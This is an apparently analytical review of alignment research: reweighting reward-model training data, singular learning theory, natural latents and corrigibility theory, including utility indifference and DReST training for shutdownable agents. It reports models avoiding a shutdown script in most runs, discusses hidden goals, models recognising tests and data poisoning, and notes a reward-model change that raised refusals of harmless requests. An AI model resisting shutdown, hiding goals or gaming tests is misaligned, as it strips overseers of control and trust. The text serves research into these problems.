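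The researchers trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, sampled parameter settings near the trained ones, and calculated how each pair affected the loss on each part of the benchmark. They then set a target of higher loss on the easy part and lower loss on the hard part, calculated a new weight for each pair from that target, and retrained the model from scratch using these weights. One version set targets for the three difficulty levels, and another split each level into five subjects.

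| Accuracy | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous (easy part) | 96.3% | 52.2% | 94.6% |

The 14-point gain on the hard part came with a 44-point drop on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the right answer is to help. Wang and colleagues found the cause by examining the weights on the training pairs. In 2,112 pairs, the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, apparently because it was penalising length. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and trained again, about two-thirds of the drop disappeared and the gain on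 the hard part remained. A developer could use this kind of diagnosis to trace a problem to a short list of training examples and find a repair.

The method is less impressive as a way of removing this bias. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and each target required a full retraining. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features from sparse autoencoders and needs no training, gained up to 13.2 points on a different reward model. A team that curated 26 million preference pairs reached 86.5% on the hard part with an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is an independent test. The changes were also far larger than the theory's guarantees cover. In the first version, about 5% of the pairs received negative weights, which the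 researchers handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

Reused without any new measurement, the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model raised the score on the hard part by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain was only 2.8 points for a model from another family. If transfer within a family holds up, a developer could do the compute-heavy sampling on a small model and apply the result to a large one.

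### Decisions it could inform

A developer can't inspect every moment of a training run, but a jump in the coefficient could show when to save a checkpoint and inspect it. In the small experiments, jumps coincided with changes in what the network had learned, but the same changes often showed up in regret or loss, which take less computation to measure. A stronger reason to track the coefficient is that it can change when behaviour doesn't. In the mouse's last phase, it drifted down although the policy hardly changed, which Elliott and colleagues attribute to training finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

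Ji and colleagues ran the only test of this idea on a billion-parameter language model with an independently identified mechanism. They identified a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B by intervening on the model's parts, then measured the local geometry of all 144 heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 checkpoints. Changes in the geometry between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in how much each part mattered, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so the measurements are better at showing when something is changing than which part is responsible. Nobody has used them to catch a fault that ordinary monitoring missed.

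The program has shown the most about choosing training data. Patterning has altered a known circuit, shifted which of two algorithms a network learns, and reduced a real bias in a model with 9 billion parameters. These results would help a developer who had decided to retrain a model choose which examples to add, remove or reweight.

A developer might also ask whether safety training changed a model deeply or only on the surface. The free-energy formula suggests the change could be superficial, because safety training usually involves far fewer examples than the training before it. When n is small, the formula can favour a simple rule that covers most cases over a more complex one that covers them all. Two models that refuse the same requests might then differ in their coefficients or susceptibilities. None of the experiments above tests this. A good test would be to train some models to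 lose a bad behaviour and others merely to hide it, then check whether the measurements differ between the two groups.

### Objections

Developers train models with gradient descent rather than Bayesian sampling. Gradient descent follows one path through the weights and may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) says only that Bayesian learning is currently the best understood way of training singular models. Wang and Murfet call the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent a hypothesis with some support, and Elliott and colleagues call it an open problem. Chen and colleagues proposed a weaker link, that each sudden change during gradient descent has a corresponding switch in the Bayesian posterior. The usual reply is that the theory should be judged by its predictions about ordinary training, and those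 predictions succeeded for the mouse, the parentheses and the reward model. But a developer can't tell from a few chosen settings when the prediction will fail, as it partly did with the almost equal strings.

Complexity also doesn't show whether a solution is safe. The simplest policy for the mouse was a bad one, but a model could equally have a simple good solution and a complicated deceptive one. Ji and colleagues likewise note that geometry alone can't identify which computation has changed. Susceptibilities partly address this because they give a separate number for each example and each part of the model, but a person still has to interpret the pattern. It is also unclear how much the theory adds to older tools, since much of what Ji and colleagues measured was ordinary curvature, or how steeply the loss rises in each direction.

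The reward model extends the evidence beyond tiny networks, but only to a relatively easy case, since a preference for long answers is easy to measure and already had a benchmark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sycophancy and reward hacking would be harder to specify because they are more entangled with signs of real quality.

Better control over what a model learns could be misused or could just make models more capable. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) lists this issue among its topics. Rosser and colleagues have already used a related calculation to poison training data so that a model behaves as an attacker wants.

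### Murfet's new organisation

The program now has far more funding. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, where Murfet was head of research, had formed a nonprofit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". It aims to develop alignment techniques that give higher confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems, through a portfolio of neglected research bets. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that the founders renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a formal verification company was already called Sequent. The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that Watanabe's theory relies on.

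Resolution is betting that theory will make alignment research easier to automate, because even a partial proof helps to decide which machine-generated ideas are worth pursuing. It plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution says in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first, and that it wants to raise larger sums once it has shown success with partly automated theory and experiments. Singular learning theory is one of several bets, so the size of the grant doesn't indicate how much confidence there is in this theory in particular.

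### The standard case

If a model passes its tests but can recognise when it is being tested, singular learning theory can't tell the developer whether it has a hidden goal. Nobody knows what learning coefficient a model with a hidden goal would have, or how often a measurement would miss one or raise a false alarm. A measurement therefore couldn't justify releasing the model or reliably show that something is wrong.

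The theory could be more useful if the developer chose to retrain. Wang and colleagues used the gap between the easy and hard parts of a benchmark to weight training data. In principle, a developer could do the same with the gap between a model's behaviour when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. To measure that gap, the developer would need situations in which the model misbehaves, which it might find by suppressing the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did. Without such situations, the developer would have no measured gap to use.

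The local learning coefficient and susceptibilities are well defined, although their estimates depend on the sampler's settings. Researchers have computed them on many small networks and on models with up to 9 billion parameters, which are smaller than frontier models. They have tested them on models with known, mild faults, such as counting parentheses, heading for the wrong corner and favouring long answers, but not on models with hidden goals. None of this work reports a developer's decision about a model it planned to release, so it gives no evidence that the theory has changed one. The theory's nearest opportunity to do so is in the choice of training data, where methods that need less compute already work.

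## Whether a model shares our concepts, and what natural abstractions would add

Probes, steering directions and susceptibilities all depend on someone matching a pattern inside a network to a human word such as "deception" or "test". The match can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate, because the network's concepts may differ from ours.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects such matches to be possible in general. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticises his natural abstraction hypothesis, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge on certain compact summaries of the world that are useful for prediction. The usual argument for the hypothesis is that most details have no predictable effect at a distance. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but the movement of each hair on the cat has no predictable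 effect on the mouse. Any other creature avoiding the cat would track much the same things.

The hypothesis combines three claims that need different evidence:

1. The world contains such summaries.
2. Trained networks use them.
3. The concepts a developer cares about, such as deception, harm or human values, are among them.

Few people dispute the first claim, since physics is full of examples. The second needs to be tested by experiment. The third matters most for release decisions and has the least support. If human values were a simple concept that most capable networks learned, even crude training methods might be enough to get a model to pursue them. If only things like trees and cars were natural abstractions, interpretability would become easier, but a developer would still not know whether a model's concept of honesty matched the developer's.

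### What makes a concept natural

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea into mathematics. A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Call it Λ, and call two observable parts of the world X₁ and X₂. Λ is a natural latent over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
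- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, with small errors in place of the zeros. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting them. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

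A coin of unknown bias shows where the errors come from. Suppose the bias (the probability of heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips the coin in two runs of 1,000. Given the bias, the two runs are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy doesn't hold, because one run determines the bias only to within about 0.03. The first run supplies about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second adds about half a bit. Longer runs don't remove this half bit, because doubling the data always adds about that much information.

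The bias still qualifies under a looser definition, called "stochastic", which allows uncertainty about Λ as long as the second part adds little information about it beyond the first. The bias satisfies this condition to within half a bit, whichever part comes first. It falls far short of the strict definition, called "deterministic", because no finite run determines the bias exactly.

A rounded bias is easier to recover but explains less of what the runs have in common. The extreme case records only whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second run has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this majority, so it is almost perfectly redundant. But the two runs share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only about 0.9 of them, so it isn't a natural latent.

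### Translating between two learners

By the theorem behind the program, if Λ mediates between the parts and another latent Λ′ can be recovered from either part, then Λ determines Λ′. The exact case has a short proof. Since Λ′ can be recovered from either part, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The parts are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So for any given value of Λ, Λ′ can take only one value.

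When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the coin example, someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still informative.

In the application to AI, the two latents belong to different learners, whom Wentworth and Lorell call Alice and Bob. Alice can stand for an auditor and Bob for a model. The theorem assumes that they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to divide the world into those parts, and each have a latent that explains everything the parts have in common. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. She needs redundancy because Bob's latent might be the whole of X₁, which trivially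 explains the link between the parts. Her latent is then a function of his only if X₁ alone reveals it. The same is true of X₂. If both learners have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

If X₁ is half of a conversation and Bob simply stores it, the theorem guarantees only that the auditor's concept can be worked out from that half, something the auditor already knew. It doesn't follow that the model works the concept out, uses it to choose its actions, or stores it along a direction that a linear probe can read. The theorem also assumes that the model and the auditor agree about the chosen parts, though they may disagree about everything else. A model that predicts people's behaviour better than the auditor does would break this assumption in the area where the auditor most wants to understand the model.

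### Turning uncertain latents into exact ones

The strict definition is easier to build on, but most of the examples that people find convincing, like the coin's bias, satisfy only the loose one. Suppose cold weather both fogs a mirror and gives someone goose pimples. Temperature explains why the two occur together, and an observer who has looked at the mirror learns little more about the temperature from the person's skin. But the observer still doesn't know the exact temperature, so temperature satisfies only the loose definition. A latent that satisfies the strict one would be something like "cold enough for fog", provided that the goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

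Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such an exact substitute always exists, with an error not much larger than the original's, and in April 2025 they offered a bounty for a proof. In August 2025 they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and said they expected nearly all their later work to build on it. Two other researchers found an invalid step in the proof, and nobody could repair it.

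A year later Lorell published a new proof, which he had built over about a month with frontier language models. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts it. Another researcher who had written the conjecture in Lean beforehand confirmed that the proof also settles his version, which makes it unlikely that the AI models proved something other than what Lorell wanted. The theorem says that for any latent Λ over two finite parts there is an exact latent Γ, computed from the parts, with

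I(X₁;X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ;X₁ | X₂) ]

Here I(A;B | D) is the information that A and B share once D is known. The left side adds up the three errors of Γ under the strict definition, and the bracket adds up the three errors of Λ under the loose one. C is a constant, and Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Others have since lowered it to 96, and experiments suggest that the true value is about 2.

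The size of C matters a great deal. For the coin, the errors in the bracket are 0, ½ and ½, which add up to 1 bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees an exact latent whose errors add up to at most 96 bits. But a useless latent that always has the same value has a total error of only 3.9 bits, which is the information the runs share. Each run would need roughly 10⁵⁸ flips before the bound was informative. If C were 2, then 1,000 flips would be enough. So the conjecture is settled in principle, but the result is not yet strong enough to use even on a case this simple. One contributor to the newer proofs also doubts that the problem is particularly important for the wider program.

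### Results that would change a decision

The most useful result for a developer would be a guarantee that the direction a probe reads as "deception" matches the concept people mean, and will continue to match it on new inputs. Without one, a developer might rely on a probe like Kumar's, which detected instructed lies perfectly but role-play lies no better than chance.

Suppose the developer holds back a model by default because it has a 2% chance of being unsafe, and will release it if that chance falls below 1%. A probe catches 90% of planted faults and flags 10% of safe models. If the probe reads the intended concept, suppose those rates also apply to natural faults. If it reads something else, suppose it flags unsafe models no more often than safe ones. A clean result then justifies release only if the developer is at least 57% confident that the probe reads the intended concept. At 40%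 confidence, a clean result leaves a 1.3% chance that the model is unsafe, and at 70% it leaves 0.8%. A certificate therefore wouldn't have to be conclusive, because evidence that raised the developer's confidence from 40% to 70% would be enough to justify release after a clean result.

Natural latents don't yet offer this, partly because the two conditions hold relative to a particular distribution of inputs. In the coin example, the majorities of the two runs agree about 98% of the time when every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, but only about 54% of the time if all the coins have biases between 0.49 and 0.51. The coins work the same way in both cases, but in the second, "mostly heads" is no longer a concept that both runs reveal. A developer who checked a concept on test inputs would have to check it again on the inputs the model receives in use, which are the inputs the developer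 has least access to.

It is also doubtful that deception is natural in this sense. A lie is a mismatch between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes, so neither the statement nor the belief alone is enough to detect it. A settled habit of lying is more like the coin's bias, since any long enough stretch of the speaker's record would reveal it. The theory might therefore suit lasting traits of a model better than single acts.

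The other result would let a developer change a model directly. Wentworth's "Retarget the Search" assumes that a capable model contains a general procedure for finding plans that achieve a goal, and an internal concept that would make a good goal, such as what the user intends. With good enough interpretability tools, a developer would locate both and rewire the procedure to use that concept as its goal. This would give the developer in the standard case an alternative to retraining, since it would replace whatever goal the model had without anyone needing to find out what that goal was.

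Critics doubt that models contain such a procedure. A model might choose the best of ten plans after doing most of the work in coming up with those ten. Changing the final choice would then achieve little. Even a textbook route-finding algorithm relies on rules of thumb fitted to its destination, which would mislead it if only the destination changed. The concept might also be too imprecise to use as a target, because a network represents things only as accurately as its training required. Critics also object that a developer cannot rewire a search procedure they have only partly identified, whereas partial interpretability can still help a human overseer notice something suspicious.

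Defenders can point out that people already redirect language models by changing the prompt. Critics agree, but reply that if this kept working for much more capable systems, alignment would not be a serious problem. The proposal is meant for models with goals that the prompt doesn't control, and it is unclear whether the search in such a model would be as easy to redirect.

### Whether networks converge

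Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence already shows a high degree of convergence. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word. Researchers find many human-readable features in neural networks, and they can merge separately fine-tuned language models into one that works. But the models they merge usually began as copies of the same model, so this is little evidence of convergence between networks that started out different.

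Their other example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even when one network is trained on images and another on text. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether pictures that are neighbours in a vision model's representation have captions that are neighbours in a language model's. The overlap rose as the language models improved, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

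Networks can score almost the same on one test and very differently on another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were also tested on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, and their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The versions must have learned different rules from the same data, and their scores on the ordinary test didn't show it.

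Results from smaller experiments are just as mixed. Image networks trained separately often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But in a 2015 comparison of such networks, some features appeared in only one of them. In a 2023 experiment on a simple algebraic task, networks with the same design that saw the data in the same order learned different representations, and learned them in different orders. The reward-model experiment by Wang and colleagues hints at the same pattern, since their data weights helped other models of the same family far more than a model of another family. The weights would probably have transferred better if the two families had represented style and quality in the same way.

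None of these experiments tests directly for natural latents. Two networks can share a representation that fails both conditions, and both might contain a natural latent in forms that a similarity score would miss. In 2022 Wentworth ran some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but they concerned an earlier version of his theory, about which information stays relevant at a distance. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* notes that stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in data, which suggests a more direct test. They appear wherever each of three variables explains what the other two share. Researchers could generate data with a known natural latent, train networks of several designs on it, and see whether a simple readout recovers the latent from all of them. They could also include a second variable that predicts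 just as well but fails the conditions, to check whether the networks are more likely to learn the natural one.

### The 2023 critique and the answers to it

The most thorough examination of the program is a 2023 critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who checked their understanding with Wentworth before publishing. They found the general idea plausible but the theory much less complete than Wentworth had suggested when he estimated that its core was about 80% finished.

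Their first objection was that the theorems deal only with information and ignore how a network encodes it. Cryptographers, for example, use functions that are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The output contains all the information in the original message, so by the theory's standards it holds the same concepts, though nobody could read them. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap. The 2025 theorem doesn't close it, because it shows that "Alice's latent is a function of Bob's" without limiting how hard that function is to compute.

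Another objection was that the results depend on how someone divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles tend to be near each other, and their positions have a correlation of 0.9. If the positions follow a normal distribution with equal spread, they share about 1.2 bits of information. A physicist could instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. Those two quantities share no information, so the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physics favours descriptions in terms of separate local regions, which leaves enough common ground for concepts to converge. Jenner was sceptical because the midpoint is a reasonable description that physicists often use. The 2025 paper assumes agreement on the parts. This may be harmless for gases, but it is a serious restriction for a language model, where an auditor could divide the activations by layer, token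 or direction.

The theory has made more progress on approximation, one of the critique's main complaints. In 2023 the main theorems described what happens infinitely far away, whereas useful concepts apply at ordinary distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but has no detectable effect in another galaxy. Wentworth conceded the point and later said the finite case had proved harder than he expected. The 2025 theorems cover finite systems, with explicit error terms.

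Chan, Lang and Jenner were also worried that the program had run no major experiments more than three years after it began, although Wentworth treats the hypothesis as mostly empirical. He answered that he was still working out what to measure, and that a premature experiment would probably measure the wrong thing. The slow pace may be partly due to the program's small size, which *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, estimates at between one and ten full-time researchers. One of the three critics later stood by the objections and wrote that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than before.

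Other critics have questioned whether evidence could count against the hypothesis. It is a claim about "most" learners, so a supporter can dismiss any pair that doesn't converge as an exception. It would be easier to test if its supporters named the class of learners in advance, for example language models above a certain size. Some ordinary concepts also fit the definition badly. Three objects on a floor are an instance of "three", but no single object reveals the number. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a close relative of natural latents, handles more complicated cases by allowing a hierarchy of latents, each shared by a different group of observations. It gives conditions under which two learners' hierarchies correspond, but it requires that a few observations be enough to determine each latent, much as natural latents do.

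### The standard case

Suppose a model passes its tests but shows signs of recognising them, and the developer wants to know whether it has a hidden goal. The natural choice of parts is the model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in use. A goal that the model hides in tests can't be recovered from its behaviour there, so it fails the redundancy condition, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

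The developer could divide up the model's activations instead. If a hidden goal affected the activations in every conversation, any large batch of activations might reveal it. The planted reward-pleasing goal behaved a little like this, since it showed up in the Jacobian lens's readings even on unrelated questions. A goal that stayed inactive until a rare trigger would not show up this way.

The concept "this is a test" is a better candidate. Artificial scenarios tend to contain many separate clues, such as implausible names and suspiciously convenient evidence, so either half of a transcript might be enough to recognise one. If so, the theory gives some reason to expect that testers and models share the concept and that the next model will have it too. This would support experiments like Anthropic's suppression of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which depend on finding the right directions.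 But the developer can already check those directions by suppressing them and seeing how the model behaves.

The theory therefore gives the developer no evidence either way about whether this model shares our concepts. A natural latent is well defined once the parts and distribution are given, but nobody has said which parts to use for deception, so "the model shares our concept of deception" is not well defined. Wentworth and Lorell work out the quantities for a coin and report no measurement on a network. The comparisons between networks, some of them large, measure similarity, which is a different property. None of the work above tests the theory on models with planted faults, and none of the system cards described earlier relies on it, so there is no sign that it has changed a release. Its most practical lesson for now is that a developer who labels a probe direction "deception" should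 test it on kinds of deception, and kinds of input, that were not used to find it.

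## What agent foundations says about a real model

The natural latents theorem applies to a model only if the model and its auditor agree about how to divide up the world. Agent foundations runs into this kind of difficulty everywhere. Its researchers prove what would follow if an agent had perfectly consistent preferences, or could always find the best plan, or had the true environment among its hypotheses. To use such a theorem on a particular model, a developer needs an argument of this form:

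1. Any agent with property P does X.
2. This model has property P.
3. So this model does X.

A proof settles the first line. The second line is a claim about a trained network, so a developer needs evidence for it, often from the same tests whose reliability is in doubt. If X is something easy to observe, such as ignoring an order to stop, a developer can test for it without the theorem. A theorem is most useful when tests reveal P but not X.

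### The shutdown problem

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and shutdown at 0. It expects its operators to press a shutdown button with probability 0.3, and it can disable the button, which lowers its payoff by 1. If it leaves the button alone, it gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that maximises expected value disables it. It does this because shutdown would interrupt its task, even if it has no wish to survive. With these numbers, it disables the button whenever the chance of shutdown is above 10%.

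Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a utility function (a score for each outcome, whose average the agent maximises) that would remove this incentive. They wanted an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses the button,
2. doesn't try to prevent the press,
3. doesn't try to cause it,
4. builds other agents only if they also obey the button,
5. and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

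The button is a small model of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction without resisting or manipulating the people who correct it. Soares and colleagues didn't expect anyone to fit this model to a real agent, but failing to achieve corrigibility seemed to them "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology".

Soares and colleagues considered two obvious fixes inadequate. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its goal and have it learn the goal from people, but it would still resist correction of mistakes in how it learns. For example, if it were instructed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it might investigate which drugs work best and resist anyone who tried to stop it. The second is to add penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button, but the agent would then have a reason to search for manipulation that the penalties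 don't cover. They think a developer shouldn't build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail.

### Repairs to the utility function

The simplest remaining repair rewards the agent with an amount c for shutting down when someone presses the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7 + 0.3c, which beats disabling it only if c is above about 6.7. But if the agent can also press the button itself and loses 1 by doing so, pressing is worth c − 1, which beats leaving the button alone once c exceeds about 11.4. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that its operators would press it.

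Any compensation c between 6.7 and 11.4 works here, but the range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulating the button, until only c = 10 is left. The right compensation also depends on how much finishing the task is worth to the agent. If that value rose to 20, an agent with a compensation of 10 would get 17 by leaving the button alone and 19 by disabling it.

Utility indifference recalculates the payment for each action. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, motivated the idea with an operator who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's utility is

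- U_N if nobody presses the button,
- U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

Here a is the agent's first action, U_N scores its normal goal, and U_S rewards shutting down. The term f(a) makes pressing and not pressing the button equally good for the agent on average. In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it, and disabling it is worth 9. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when told to and never gives up any utility just to make a press more or less likely. The design still fails, for two reasons.

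The term f compensates the agent for damaging its own ability to shut down. Suppose the agent writes the software for some heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the button would lower the agent's utility by 0.01. If the machinery kept running after a press, U_S would be 1,000 lower, but f would rise by the same 1,000. The agent therefore avoids the 0.01 loss by not making the machinery obey the button, which violates the requirement about building other agents.

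The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, because its expected utility depends only on the cases in which nobody does. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so building the arm is worth 10. A more capable agent might arrange its own shutdown after any disappointing result, or try to stop its operators from shutting it down after good news.

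Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery problem but makes agents take bad gambles. *Human Control* (2023), which focuses on a single yes-or-no shutdown instruction, also concludes that utility indifference removes an agent's incentive to control the instruction but does not fully secure corrigibility.

In all these results, P is "maximises this utility function". Developers can't check whether a language model does this, and they couldn't install such a function either, because they train a model on examples and rewards and don't write its goals down. The failures are still useful for design, since they show how a plausible incentive can go wrong.

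### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved results that don't depend on a particular utility function. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six premises of the first theorem:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
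3. It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
4. It doesn't mind swapping one prize in a lottery for another that it likes equally.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
6. It cares about what results from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects from staying on to the one it expects from shutdown, it reliably prevents the button from being pressed. If it prefers shutdown, it causes the button to be pressed. Thornley also shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button.

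An agent that liked both prospects equally would leave the button alone. But if the agent's preferences are complete, then for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. A tiny improvement to the prospect of staying on would then break the tie, and the agent would resist shutdown again.

Thorstad focuses on the sixth premise. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still drop it when its owner says so, because the command changes its preferences. Similarly, an agent that respects people's wishes might disable a button nobody had mentioned but leave it alone once asked to shut down. The request could also change the agent's beliefs. If it came to think there was a 5% chance that carrying on would lead to an outcome worth −300 instead of 10, carrying on would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, which is less than the 0 it gets from shutting down.

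This reply works only if the outcome that alarms the operators is also bad by the agent's own standards. The agent studying drugs to maximise satisfaction would learn from a shutdown request that its operators disagreed, but might learn nothing it cared about. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent can still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The disagreement is therefore about how far a misaligned model's values would differ from ours, which the theorem doesn't settle.

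Some evidence suggests that models usually allow shutdown when clearly asked. In an experiment Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the prompt asked them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A separate team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. When models avoided shutdown, they were mostly finishing the work they were given, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the shutdown problem.

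A related theorem by Krakovna and Kramár assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that does perfectly on the training data. Under this assumption, if a sufficiently patient agent in a new situation can shut down or move to any of nine states that it can keep returning to, it would favour shutdown at most about one time in ten. Thorstad objects that networks learn general features, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Singular learning theory also contradicts the equal-likelihood assumption, because it predicts that learners favour simpler solutions. However, the favoured solution may not accept shutdown.

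### Agents without preferences about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with incomplete preferences. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. An agent satisfies POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) if it has preferences between trajectories that end at the same time but none between trajectories that end at different times. Such an agent should pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length. Lacking a preference is different from valuing two options equally, because a small improvement to one option doesn't make the agent prefer it.

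Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies what he calls Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximises expected utility but treats the probabilities of different trajectory lengths as fixed. Suppose an agent scores 4 if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, and early shutdown has a probability of 0.3. The agent can give up 1 point, whenever shutdown comes, to lower that probability to 0.05. Its expected score is 8.2 if it keeps the point and 8.7 if it gives it up, so an ordinary maximiser gives it up. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for each length. Giving up the point would leave it with 3 instead of 4 if shutdown comes early, and 9 instead of 10 if it comes late, so it keeps the point.

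Researchers train for this with a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through a series of runs in situations that look identical to it, and in run i the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) · c/m

where n is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.8, and the agent chose the long one in all of its first four runs. In the fifth run, collecting everything at the long length earns 0.64 and collecting everything at the short length earns 1.56. Dividing by m means that a long run with bigger coins earns no more than a short one. Since the agent can't tell which run it is in, it does best by choosing each length half the time.

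### What the training achieved

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024) first tried DReST on very simple agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) moved to neural networks. Each board had a default shutdown time and a button that delayed it. The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps, then tested them on new boards.

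Cullen and colleagues scored usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Neutrality was the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length and 1 for an even split between two. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0 on neutrality, and DReST agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. A score of 0.75 still corresponds to an uneven split, with one of two lengths chosen about 79% of the time. The DReST agents were also more useful on new boards (0.74, compared with 0.67 for ordinary PPO agents and 0.64 for ordinary A2C agents), although the ordinary agents did better on the boards they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomness reduced overfitting.

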